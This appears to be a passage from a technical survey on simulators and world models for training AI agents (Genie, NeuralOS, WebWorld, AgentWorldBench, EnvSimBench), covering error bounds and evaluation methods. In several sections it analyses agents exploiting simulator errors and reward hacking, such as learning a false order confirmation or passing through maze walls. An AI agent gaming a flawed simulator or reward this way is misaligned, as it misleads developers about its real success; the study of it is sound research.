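Google DeepMind (2024) followed with Genie 2, which turned a single image into a 3D world that a player could explore with a keyboard and mouse. Sessions lasted up to a minute, according to The Decoder's *DeepMind's Genie 2 generates playable 3D worlds from single images*, and only a distilled version with lower image quality ran in real time.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that Genie 3, released in August 2025, ran at 24 frames per second in 720p, kept its worlds largely consistent for several minutes, and had a visual memory reaching back about one minute. Users could also change the world with text, for instance by altering the weather or adding a character. These changes did not have to come from the agent, which had a narrow range of actions. Genie 3 received the agent's movements but not its goal, which is useful for training because a simulator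 given the goal might show the agent succeeding.

Google DeepMind released Genie 4 as a research preview on 27 October 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, users can type instructions while the simulation runs to move the camera, change the weather or introduce characters. The system also generates sound and speech. One of Google's Gemini models, Gemini Omni, anchors the simulation in how real things look and behave, while others interpret the user's prompt and plan sequences of events. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, adds that Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks the prompt's goal into steps, monitors the frames as they appear and revises the steps if the user intervenes.

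A written plan can remain available after earlier frames are gone, which should help with long sequences, but it also creates a risk for training. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a plan for a task and passed the steps to Genie 4 as captions during the simulation. If a caption says that the robot picks up a pipette, Genie 4 may show a successful grip even if the robot's movements would not have achieved one.

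According to press reports by Gangwar and The Indian Express, Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. The implied one-minute limit for Genie 3 fits its one-minute memory better than the "several minutes" of consistency that Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported. Google DeepMind lists among Genie 4's limitations that it supports a few minutes of continuous interaction, but this refers to session length, and a session can continue after details have begun to change.

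According to the same list, visual details can drift and objects can appear or disappear, especially in long sessions, after several complex edits or while the user moves around. Legible text often appears only if it was in the description of the world. Interactions between several independent characters remain difficult. When Google later opened Genie 4 to subscribers, its *Genie 4 is now available* still recommended Genie 3 for longer runs, with up to three minutes per generation, and named long-term scene permanence as an unsolved problem.

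### Drift, lost facts and memory

Drift and forgetting are separate faults, so a model can produce sharp frames for an hour and still forget. Drift comes from errors that pass from each frame to the next, and training on damaged or self-generated histories reduces it. Forgetting happens when the frames that the model receives no longer contain an earlier fact.

Oasis is an imitation of Minecraft from the companies Decart and Etched. Willison (2024) found that when the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, a new world replaced the old surroundings. A frame full of sky contains almost no information about the landscape, so the model had to generate a new one when the player looked down again.

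The simplest remedy is to store more of the past. Li, Meng and colleagues describe systems that keep a long sequence of frames and compress the older ones more strongly, and others that keep a running summary of the history. Some systems store each frame with the camera's position and direction. When the player returns to a place, the system retrieves frames whose field of view overlaps with the current one and gives them to the model as a reference.

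Relying on stored frames works well while the scene doesn't change. But if the player destroys a building, walks away and comes back, the stored frames may show the building intact, and the model may restore it. A shopping site would cause the same problem. If an agent views a lamp's product page, adds the lamp to its cart from another page and returns, the stored image of the product page still shows a "0" beside the cart.

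Newer systems try to estimate the current state of unseen parts of the world. ActWorld keeps the frames in which an event changed an object, so a frame showing a collapsing building would stay available. PERSIST maintains a three-dimensional internal state, updates it as the scene changes, and uses it to guide image generation. AnimeGamer predicts values such as a character's stamina at each step, although those values don't directly control the next image. Li, Meng and colleagues judge that such methods work in their own domains, but that frequent interactions remain a problem because small update errors can add up to a large one.

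Even a complete record of past images would leave out some facts about a game. In a fight, the same blow may kill an enemy or only wound it, depending on how much health the enemy has left. If the game doesn't display that number, two identical scenes can have different outcomes, and a model trained to predict images can't reliably predict which will follow. An ordinary game engine stores the number as a variable. Some systems therefore store the state in program code and use a video model to draw it.

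### Predicting a computer screen

*NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied frame prediction to an entire desktop. Its model receives mouse movements, clicks and key presses, and draws the screen of Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. A recurrent network tracks the state of the computer in an internal summary, which it updates at every step, and a diffusion model draws the screen from that summary. In principle, the summary can retain information that a short history of frames would lose, such as that a folder is open behind another window.

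The recordings used to train NeuralOS combined random input with more realistic sessions by AI agents. Rivard and colleagues report that the model tracks the mouse accurately and reliably predicts changes such as an application opening. They also made synthetic recordings of DOOM running on a desktop where it wasn't installed, and the model learned to simulate launching and playing it. Developers could use this method to give agents practice with software that doesn't exist yet, but the simulated desktop will also reproduce anything false in the recordings.

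A model that redraws every pixel uses much of its capacity on unchanged regions, as a text simulator does when it rewrites a whole page. *Computer-Using World Model*, a paper under anonymous review for a 2026 conference, describes CUWM, which addresses this problem in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. If the agent clicks on column H of a spreadsheet, a vision-language model (which takes images as well as text) first writes that column H becomes selected and highlighted and the rest stays unchanged. An image-editing model then applies that description to the old screenshot. Ding and colleagues' DynaWeb also describes the change before applying it, but it edits text. An image editor, however, can alter letters and lines that should stay the same.

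To create training data for the first stage, GPT-5 compared screenshots from before and after recorded actions and described the differences. Reinforcement learning then rewarded predicted descriptions that a judge found correct and that were close to a target length. The judge's average score rose from 0.60 for the untrained model to 0.68 after supervised training and 0.69 after reinforcement learning. GPT-5 was also the judge, so any mistake in how it reads screenshots could affect both the training descriptions and the scores.

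A second test, closer to what an agent needs, compared the next action an agent chose from the real screenshot with the one it chose from CUWM's predicted description. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, the choices matched 56% of the time, up from 50% before training. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreement rose from 39% to 47%. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the format, since a short description of a change omits most of what a screenshot contains. These rates are low for a single step, and an imagined rollout needs many steps. CUWM was used for lookahead rather than to train agents.

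Among simulators of mobile apps, ViMo and MobileDreamer draw the next screen, while MobileWorldBench favours describing its meaning in words. A description is easier to get right, but it may leave out the layout an agent needs to click in the correct place.

### Why text and exact state are harder than scenery

A misplaced branch in a simulated forest may not affect where a player walks, but one wrong digit on a screen can change a price or a date. Image-based training gives that digit very little weight. A digit 10 pixels wide and 16 high covers less than 0.01% of a 1,920 by 1,080 screen. If every pixel in it were wrong by the full range from black to white and the rest of the screen were perfect, the PSNR would be about 41. That is better than the 29.4 scored by GameNGen's frames, which people could barely tell from the real game.

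Compression makes small characters even harder to reproduce. Stable Diffusion's original decoder blurred fine details in DOOM, especially in the status bar, so Valevski and colleagues trained it further on game images. A web page at normal size has far more small text than the status bar.

The text on a simulated web page has to be correct as well as legible. Genie 3 and Genie 4 produce legible text mainly when the user has supplied it in advance, but an agent usually opens a new page to find out what it says. The page also has to agree with earlier ones. If the cart held two lamps at $30 each and shipping was free, a total of $64 is wrong, even though the picture looks normal.

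A model can avoid drawing text by predicting code for a browser to display. Xiao and colleagues' WebWorld can predict a page as HTML, which a browser could then render, giving the agent an image with legible text and a proper layout. The model would not have to produce pixels, but it would still have to predict the page's content correctly, such as the total in a shopping cart.

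## Theory: how a simulator's errors become an agent's errors

A wrong digit on one simulated page may be harmless, or may change every page after it. Reinforcement learning theory gives an upper limit on the harm from such errors, based on the largest error the simulator can make in one step and the number of steps in the task.

### From one wrong step to a wrong success rate

The usual measure of error in a single step is total variation. Let $P$ be the real environment's probabilities for what happens after an action, and $\hat P$ the simulator's. Then

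$$\text{TV}(P, \hat P) = \max_A |P(A) - \hat P(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} |P(s') - \hat P(s')|,$$

which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any event $A$. Suppose a "Pay" button really leads to a confirmation 95% of the time and to an error message 5% of the time, while the simulator has 97% and 3%. The total variation is 0.02.

The two distributions have the remaining 0.98 in common, so real and simulated steps can be paired in such a way that they have the same outcome 98% of the time. After the same outcome, the same policy can take the same action, and the next pair of steps again agrees with a probability of at least 0.98. If the error is at most $e$ in every situation, two rollouts of $T$ steps are identical with a probability of at least $(1-e)^T$. Identical rollouts succeed or fail together. For a task whose only reward is 1 for success at the end,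 without discounting, the real success rate $J(\pi)$ and the simulated one $\hat J(\pi)$ therefore satisfy

$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le 1 - (1-e)^T.$$

With $e = 0.02$, the limit is about 0.10 for 5 steps, 0.26 for 15 and 0.45 for 30. An agent that completes 70% of its 30-step tasks in such a simulator could have a real success rate as low as 25%.

Lobel and Parr (2024) used this overlap argument in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* and constructed a case that reaches the limit. A similar case on the web would be a real site that never fails and a simulator that has a 2% chance of sending the agent to a dead end at each step. Over 30 steps, the agent always succeeds on the site but only 55% of the time in the simulator. Most errors do less damage, because an agent can often go back or reload the page. Adding up the errors of each step gives a looser limit. After 60 steps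 it reaches 1.2, although two success rates can't differ by more than 1.

The discounted form of the bound is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 to analyse exploration. Here every step can give a reward between 0 and 1, and the simulated reward is wrong by at most $e_R$:

$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le \frac{e_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

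$1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count towards the return. Doubling it doubles the error that wrong rewards can cause and about quadruples the error that wrong transitions can cause. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $e = 0.02$ and correct rewards, the lemma gives an error bound of 198, although no return can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr's tighter version gives 66.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from these coefficients that reward errors are less serious than transition errors. This holds if the return is the sum of many small rewards. But if the only reward comes at the end, a judge that accepts a false order confirmation gets the whole return wrong. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) keeps the two errors in separate terms and derives how to divide a fixed budget between recording more transitions and labelling more rewards.

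### Why training makes errors count for more

The $e$ in these bounds is the worst error anywhere, which nobody can measure on the web. Developers measure average error on recorded data instead. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) includes a version of the lemma that uses an average, but that average is over the situations the policy visits in the simulator, and those change during training.

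Suppose a simulator handles 99 kinds of click perfectly and always gets one wrong, and the recordings contain all 100 equally often. If that error is the false order confirmation after "Add to Cart", an agent that learns to exploit it can approach 100% success in the simulator and zero on the real site, even though the simulator's average error on the recordings is only 0.01. The 2022 survey gives a bound for this situation, with an extra term for how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) likewise points out that a model with 99% average accuracy can fail on one crucial transition, which an agent can then learn to visit repeatedly.

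Choosing between finished policies by their simulated scores causes a similar problem. Take two policies:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |

A developer who trusts the simulator picks B, expecting 60% success, but gets 30%, when A would have given 50%. If the simulator had instead underestimated B by 0.3, B would have scored 0 and the developer would have picked A. An error of this size therefore changes the choice only when it is an overestimate of B.

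The more policies a simulator scores, the more likely it is that at least one will score well above its true success rate. If 100 policies all succeed 30% of the time in the real environment, and their simulated scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the best simulated score will be about 0.55. More rollouts in the same simulator won't correct this, because the errors come from the simulator itself and not from sampling noise. Reinforcement learning searches much more thoroughly than picking the best of 100, since each update moves the policy towards whatever the simulator scores highly.

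Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. A common defence is to fit one model for choosing a policy and another, on separate data, for evaluating it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that this can fail even when both models are accurate on held-out data. They built a synthetic version of a problem in which an algorithm assigns refugees to cities to raise employment, but made it impossible for any assignment to beat a random one. The standard evaluation still reported gains of around 60%. Separate data removes errors that come from chance, but two models of the same type can share a systematic bias. Their problem involves one decision per person instead of a long rollout, but the argument should carry over to web simulators, where a second language model is a poor check on the first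 if both make the same errors about how shops work.

The curse doesn't always appear. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) trained 45 policies for each of two simulated bodies, a runner and a walker, and ranked them with a learned model. They then drew pools of these policies and measured how far the real return of the model's top-ranked policy fell short of the best in each pool. As the pools grew from 8 policies to 32, the normalised shortfall for the walker rose from 0.047 to 0.083. For the runner, it was tiny throughout and became smaller.

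Lobel and Parr show that, in the worst case, the policy with the highest simulated return can fall short of the best policy's true return by twice the error bound for a single policy. This is because the simulator may underestimate the best policy's return by the full bound and overestimate the chosen policy's return by the same amount. At 30 steps and $e = 0.02$, the possible loss is 0.91 out of 1, so the guarantee rules out very little.

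Chen and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for DreamGym. If each update changes the policy only slightly, the real improvement is at least the simulated improvement minus terms for reward error and transition error. This guarantees progress only while the simulated improvement is larger than those terms, so a developer needs to know how large they are to use the guarantee.

### When a simulator reverses a preference

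*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by Logan Bhamidipaty and colleagues, gives exploitation a formal definition based on rankings. A simulator is exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

Policies A and B in the table are such a pair. The definition is broader than the everyday meaning of exploitation because it also covers a reversal between two bad policies that training would never produce.

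The main theorem applies to any policy set that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, a simulator can avoid reversals only if it ranks all the policies in the same order as their real returns, or if every policy has the same return either in the simulator or in reality. The proof compares the direction of change in action probabilities that most increases the real return at each policy with the direction that most increases the simulated return. If the directions differ at some policy, a small step can raise the simulated return and lower the real one, so the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If they agree at every policy, the two rankings are identical.

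Considering only good policies doesn't rule out a reversal, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best. But it proves only that a reversal exists, which might amount to a difference of one success in a million attempts.

The definition follows one that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, in which the environment stays fixed and an agent scores well on a flawed reward function without achieving what its designers wanted. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove a theorem about reversed returns that covers both reward hacking and simulator exploitation. They also show that any pair of policies that exploits a simulator is a case of reward hacking in the real environment under some reward function. The converse is false, because if the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, a wrong reward function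 can reverse a preference between policies but a wrong simulator cannot.

The two problems also differ when the policy set is finite, such as a shortlist of ten saved versions of an agent. For reward functions, apart from some degenerate cases, there is always an imperfect but safe substitute, which scores some policies equally when the true reward separates them but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Simulators have no such general guarantee. The counterexample has two states and three policies: one always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so in only one of the states. Every possible simulator ranks these three correctly, so there is no imperfect ranking, and therefore no imperfect but safe one. The missing guarantee therefore doesn't make exploitation inevitable on a shortlist. A simulator may rank ten particular agents perfectly, but no known general condition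 determines when it will.

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, the paper also defines a relaxed notion. A simulator is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if two policies exist for which reality prefers one by more than $\varepsilon$ and the simulator prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. For A and B, the real gap is 0.2 and the simulated gap 0.1, so the pair counts for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. A reversal of this kind requires the simulator to be wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ about at least one of the two policies, and Lobel and Parr's bound excludes that if the horizon is short enough. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and a worst-case error of $e$, the longest safe effective horizon is

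$$H(\varepsilon, e) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/e}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $e = 0.02$, this is about 8 steps. Reducing $e$ to a quarter of that, 0.005, extends it only to about 15. The same reasoning works for a single reward at the end. With $e = 0.02$, reversals of more than 0.1 in success rate are impossible up to five steps, which is also the length at which Ding and colleagues cut off DynaWeb's imagined rollouts.

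The bound is exact for the worst case but predicts particular cases poorly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared it with the actual reversals in some three-state examples with an effective horizon of 10. A simulator with a worst-case error of 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66, while one with a smaller worst-case error of 0.64 had a reversal of 4.35. Another, with a worst-case error of 0.14, had no reversals.

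### How far the assumptions fit language agents

The theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, an agent that sees the full state, and a reward function that is the same in the simulator and in reality. A web agent doesn't meet the second assumption because it sees only a page. The theory can still apply if the whole interaction so far counts as the state. With limits on page length and number of steps, the number of possible histories is finite, though astronomically large. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave partially observable environments to future work.

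A language model's policy usually gives every possible output at least a tiny probability, as the theorem's proof requires. But changing the model's weights can't adjust its behaviour after each history independently, because there are far more histories than weights. The set of policies the network can represent therefore contains no open subset, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The local argument still holds, however, so wherever the gradients of the real and simulated returns with respect to the weights point in different directions, some update raises the simulated return and lowers the real one.

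Simia, DynaWeb and DreamGym don't satisfy the assumption that the simulator and the real environment share a reward function. In these systems, an agent can gain reward from a wrong page, a wrong verdict, or both.

Total variation is the hardest part of the bound to apply. A real site usually returns one specific page, and a text simulator assigns almost no probability to that exact text. If pages are compared word for word, the error is close to 1 at every step, even when only the wording of a product description differs, and the bound then allows any success rate. A figure such as 0.02 makes sense only as the chance of an error that affects what happens later in the task, so applying the theory requires defining which errors matter.

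### Errors that leave the ranking intact

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supply one. Many learning algorithms estimate a policy's return by repeatedly computing

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma v(s')\right],$$

the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, where $v$ is the current estimate of how valuable each state is. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions, if they give the same result for every combination. A simulated product page with an invented description passes this test if the agent's prospects from that page are the same as from the real one.

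Dann and colleagues give the example of a room where a television shows static. A model that leaves out the static does badly on a test of how fully it reproduces the room, but it predicts every policy's return correctly. They warn against weakening the requirement to matching only the best achievable return, because a model could meet it and still assign that return to the wrong policy.

Fewer models qualify as equivalent to the environment when equivalence is required for more policies and value functions. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, 39,600 numbers describe the transitions. By Grimm and colleagues' formula, requiring equivalence for 4 sufficiently different policies and 10 independent value functions leaves at most 36,000 of them free to vary. With 100 independent value functions, only the true transitions qualify.

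Ordinary training, which web simulators such as WebWorld use, aims for the best average predictions rather than value equivalence. Grimm and colleagues prove that the model with the best average predictions may not be value equivalent, even when a value-equivalent model of the same size exists. They fitted models for each aim to data from random actions in small test problems, including a grid of four rooms and a pole balanced on a cart. Planning with the value-equivalent models generally gave better results in the actual environment, especially when the models had little capacity.

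Training in a simulator is meant to produce new policies, so it is hard to know in advance which policies the model will have to handle. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns a model that predicts rewards, values and moves without having to reproduce the screen. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that this model generally can't evaluate policies accurately, and that it becomes less accurate the more a policy differs from the one that collected its data. MuZero's planning stays close to the moves its policy already favours, where the model is more accurate.

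Ranking policies correctly requires even less than predicting their returns correctly. If a simulator underrates every policy by 0.2, it still puts them in the right order. Ariq and Ahmad show that the error in a comparison is exactly the difference between the two policies' errors, so any error they share cancels out. The rollouts in their experiment lasted 500 steps, long enough to make a worst-case bound nearly useless, but the learned model's ranking still agreed closely with the real one. The rank correlation was 0.96 for the runner and 0.80 for the walker, where 1 is perfect agreement.

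They then gave ten policies per task another 500 updates inside the fixed model. Real returns fell by an average of 22 for the runner and 29 for the walker. The original policies' returns had ranged from about 40 to 116 for the runner and 24 to 171 for the walker. A simulator that can rank existing agents may therefore still be unsafe to train them in. Predicted returns did not rise on average, so a policy can get worse in reality without the inflated simulated score that would suggest it was exploiting the simulator's errors.

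### What a developer can calculate

Under this bound, guaranteeing that the simulated success rate stays within 0.10 of the real one over 30 steps requires a worst-case error of about 0.0035 per step, or one consequential mistake in roughly 285 steps. A less accurate simulator may still train a good agent. The formulas also explain why developers try short rollouts from real states, and why some penalise returns where the simulator is uncertain.

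Theory can't supply the value of $e$ for a particular shop or terminal, or predict whether an agent will find a given error in training. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) note in *RENEW* that agents tend to exploit errors where the model has seen little data. In their maze example, a simulated agent reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. This tendency helps in deciding where to look for errors, but it is an empirical pattern that doesn't follow from the theorems.

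Real trials can reveal a reversal directly, and a large reversal doesn't take many trials to detect. If A and B each attempt 100 real tasks, the difference between success rates of 50% and 30% is about three times its standard error. Guarantees for a whole pool of candidates require many more trials. Ariq and Ahmad designed a procedure that eliminates a policy only when real rollouts show with high confidence that it is inferior. With 64 real episodes, the procedure could certify a winner in 13% of the runner's pools and none of the walker's.

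## Prediction tests: how closely simulators match the real environment

The per-step error in the theoretical bounds has to be measured. Usually, the tester gives the simulator a recorded history from the real environment and the action that came next, and the simulator predicts what the agent will see. The tester then compares the prediction with what the real environment returned. Research groups compare them in different ways, and a simulator can do well on one measure and badly on another.

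### What each measure misses

Suppose a real cart page lists two lamps at $30 each and a total of $60, but the simulator predicts the same page with a total of $64.

The strictest measure, exact match, accepts a prediction only if every character agrees. It catches a wrong total, but it also rejects an otherwise correct page whose clock is a minute off. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) applied exact matching to simulated software tools. When the tool should report an error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the expected reply only 15% of the time. It tended to produce the right message, such as "Security not found", without the structured wrapper the real tool puts around it.

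Structural similarity compares how the elements of two pages are arranged, and text overlap counts the words they share. If a simulator predicts a 300-line cart page and gets one line wrong, it scores nearly perfectly on both measures. A simulator that ignored the action and copied the old page would also score well when the action changes little. On the open web, Xiao and colleagues found that HTML varies so much that structural scores were low for every model, and that text overlap could not separate good simulators from bad ones when the changes were complex.

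A language model judge can overlook harmless differences, but the tester has to define which ones are harmless. Xiao and colleagues prompt the judge to look for the main effect of the action and ignore minor differences in content. If the action was to open the cart, the page with the $64 total might get full marks.

Another test is to show a judge the real page and the simulated one and ask which is real. In this example, a judge that adds up the prices would spot the fake. If the simulator had also changed the price of each lamp to $32, the simulated page would look as genuine as the real one.

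Task-level agreement depends on how the agent uses the prediction. The CUWM test measured this agreement by comparing an agent's choices from predicted descriptions with its choices from real screenshots. The $64 total doesn't matter if the agent presses "Pay" either way, but it makes the agent fail a task that asks for the total. This measure is the closest to what training needs, though its result holds only for the agent and tasks tested.

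### Scoring predictions against the real output

In June 2026 the Qwen Team released AgentWorldBench together with the simulator described in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. The team had five models work as agents on tasks from nine existing benchmarks, including OSWorld, recorded how the real environments responded, and turned the recordings into 2,170 test steps. From each recording in a text environment, it took the first step, the last step and three in between, then kept a random half of the resulting samples. These samples range from first steps, where the simulator has no history to rely on, to last steps, where the history is longest. Histories can be very long, with inputs for tool use averaging 59,300 tokens.

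The judge, GPT-5.2, sees the real output next to the prediction. It gives each of five qualities a score from 1 to 5:

- format, such as valid JSON or a correct command prompt;
- factuality, meaning whether file contents, search results and other facts are right;
- consistency within the output and with earlier steps;
- realism, or how well the output matches the real environment's style and behaviour;
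- quality, meaning that it leaves out nothing important and is not padded.

The average, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, is the main score.

The judge's instructions also deal with the main weakness of exact matching. Output that follows from the action, such as the result of a calculation, must match exactly. Details that were already on the machine, such as the version of an installed compiler, only have to be plausible, because the simulator had no access to them. Timestamps and process numbers need the right format and a possible value. These rules are fairer than exact matching, but they count a plausible wrong version number as correct even if the agent's next step depends on it.

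Qwen-AgentWorld-397B, the larger of the team's two simulators, came first with 58.71, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 58.25. It led in only two of the seven domains:

| Domain | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools (MCP) | 70.10 | GPT-5.4 |
| Search | 37.82 | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B |
| Terminal | 59.18 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Software engineering | 68.49 | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B |
| Android | 61.74 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
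| Web | 54.66 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Desktop | 70.20 | Claude Opus 4.6 |

Search is the hardest to simulate because the simulator has to know what is on the web, which keeps changing, and every model did badly at it. Factuality was also the weakest of the five qualities across models. The averages overstate simulators' factual accuracy because a wrong search result can still earn points for format and consistency.

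The lead of 0.46 points over GPT-5.4 is too small to be good evidence that the simulator is better. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points (an assumed figure), each model's average would have a standard error of about half a point. The developers of the winning simulator also built the test. They kept its data sources separate from the training data, which guards against memorisation. But the simulator's reinforcement learning rewards came mostly from a judge using the same five criteria as the test, so the simulator, unlike its competitors, had been trained for this kind of marking.

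One of the team's own experiments raises the same doubt. The team used reinforcement learning to train a general model, which had no simulator training, on terminal data alone. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its search score rose from 20.2 to 32.0. Software engineering and tool use also improved, and the gains appeared within the first ten training steps. The Qwen Team concludes that the model learned general rules about how environments respond to actions. But learning what the judge scores highly in any domain would produce the same pattern, and ten steps of terminal training seem few for learning how search engines behave.

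The overall gain from simulator training is large enough to take more seriously. Training raised the 397-billion-parameter model's score from 54.74 to 58.71 and the 35-billion-parameter model's from 47.73 to 56.39. General progress in language models is a less reliable source of improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 56.59, below the older Opus 4.6's 57.80, mainly because it scored 15 points lower on tools. The published results include no Claude models newer than Opus 4.8.

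### Looking real and being right

Xiao and colleagues' WebWorld-Bench measures factuality and realism separately. For the Factuality Score, GPT-4o compares the predicted page with the real one and gives 1.0 if the action's main effect is clearly there, 0.7 if it is mostly there, 0.4 if the right kind of element changed but in largely the wrong way, and 0 if the effect is missing. For the Web Turing Score, GPT-4o sees both pages without labels and picks the more believable one. If the simulated pages were indistinguishable from real ones, GPT-4o would pick them about 50% of the time.

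The test covers nine dimensions. Four concern behaviour: consistency over more than ten steps, moves to a new page, small changes such as a ticked checkbox, and work across several tabs. Four repeat the prediction task in other page formats, including HTML and XML. In the ninth, the simulator describes the change in ordinary language.

WebWorld-32B's factuality averaged 71.0, close to Claude Opus 4.1's 71.3. It scored 79.0 for work across several tabs and 77.0 for long interactions, but 63.0 for HTML and only 38.5 for descriptions in words. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.1's descriptions to the real ones 63% of the time, even though their factuality was only 29.4. The judge evidently favored fluent prose even when it described the wrong change.

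As with AgentWorldBench, the test favored its builders' own model. Xiao and colleagues produced the test data with the same pipeline as WebWorld's training data, although they held the test examples out of training. Some competitors were at a further disadvantage because they had learned other formats. Word2World, an earlier simulator, scored 7.0 for factuality, largely because it outputs pages as a flat stream of text.

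Xiao and colleagues also report that WebWorld tends to generate overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action. An average score does not record the direction of errors. A simulator that wrongly rejects 5% of orders could get the same factuality score as one that wrongly accepts 5%, but only the second rewards an agent for orders that would fail in the real environment.

### How far to trust the judges

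The Qwen Team checked its judge by having Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 score the same predictions. Gemini was the most lenient and GPT-5.2 the strictest, but they ranked the tested models in almost the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. The team chose GPT-5.2 because it was best at picking out the real output when given a real and a simulated one side by side.

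These correlations measure agreement on how the models rank, based on each model's average score over 2,170 predictions. Two judges could disagree about many individual predictions and still rank the models the same way, because much of the disagreement cancels out in the averages. The models' scores also range from about 43 to 59, so most pairs are easy to rank. The result supports the claim that GPT-5.4 simulates better than MiniMax-M2.7, which scored 46.12, but it is much weaker support for using a judge's verdict on a single page as a training reward.

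Xiao and colleagues repeated part of their test with Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge, and most of the ranking stayed the same. But with GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost tied on factuality, at 59.5 and 59.7. With Claude as the judge, GPT-4o fell to 51.6 while Claude Sonnet stayed at 59.9. Each judge gave relatively higher scores to the model from its own developer. Two judges are too few to prove favouritism, but a gap this large is a reason to distrust close results from any single judge.

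### When an action changes something

EnvSimBench gets the right answers by running its environments, which are ordinary programs, so it needs no judge. It has 400 samples from 167 small synthetic applications, such as a fund manager or a login system. The simulator receives the complete stored state before the action, the agent's tool call, and the code that the tool runs. It has to predict both the reply the agent sees and every change to the stored state. Web simulators normally have neither the state nor the code, so in this respect the test is easier than simulating a website.

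Liu and colleagues tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the action changed nothing, the models predicted the new state correctly in 99% to 100% of cases. When it changed something, they were right in only 10% to 23%. A larger follow-up with 100 samples for each number of changes shows how accuracy falls:

| Changes to the stored state | Correct reply (range across models) | Correct new state (range across models) |
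|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57–69% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 27–95% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 33–93% | 22–39% |
| 5 | 27–87% | 1–6% |
| 7 | 11–89% | 6–24% |
| 12 | 23–56% | 0–10% |

The partial recovery at seven changes comes from repetitive updates. In one sample, the agent blocks ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar, and six of the seven models predicted all ten changes correctly because the changes follow the same pattern. Checking a one-time login code makes only five changes, but they are of different kinds, and all seven models failed.

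Exact matching partly explains these failures. In the login example, one model identified all five fields and got only the verification time wrong, by about 34 seconds. No simulator could have predicted that time from the code. But among cases with three or more changes, such unpredictable fields appear in only 23% to 28% of the failures. Even if those failures all counted as successes, the best model would still get fewer than half of the cases right.

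Other failures are plain mistakes. In one sample, an agent submits three valid wildlife sightings, but four models rejected them for false reasons, and three of those models labeled ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 invalid. In another, the agent marks a task as completed, and DeepSeek-V3.2 output that it was already complete, although the state in its prompt listed it as in progress. The models seem to predict how such software usually behaves, even when they are given the code. With reasoning mode on, their accuracy on state-changing actions was still between 19% and 25%.

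The gap between the two columns matters most for training. In failures with three or more changes, four of the seven models still gave exactly the right reply at least half the time. An agent that reads "order updated" could not tell from that message that the underlying order is wrong. Similarly, a web simulator without a database can confirm that a lamp is in the cart and later generate a page where the cart is empty. A test that compares one page at a time would count the confirmation as correct.

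Average scores also depend heavily on the mix of actions. A simulator that always predicts "nothing changes" would get 25% of EnvSimBench's states right, because a quarter of the samples have no change. The seven models scored between 32.5% and 42.3%. Recordings of ordinary browsing contain a lot of scrolling and reading, so a simulator could get a similar average on them while doing even worse on the few steps that place orders or save settings.

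### From one step to a whole rollout

Ding and colleagues' error analysis of DynaWeb's simulator separates small changes from new pages. For actions that change only part of a page, the predicted description of the change matched the reference 97% of the time. About 36% of the actions opened a substantially different page. GPT-5 scored those predictions out of 4, with one point each for correctly interpreting the action, reasoning coherently, predicting the right page and avoiding invented content. The average was 3.4, and about 12% of the predictions were wholly wrong.

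Neither figure sounds alarming for a single step. To see what they imply for a rollout, treat 3% and 12% as the chances of an error at each kind of step:

$$0.64 \times 0.03 + 0.36 \times 0.12 \approx 0.062.$$

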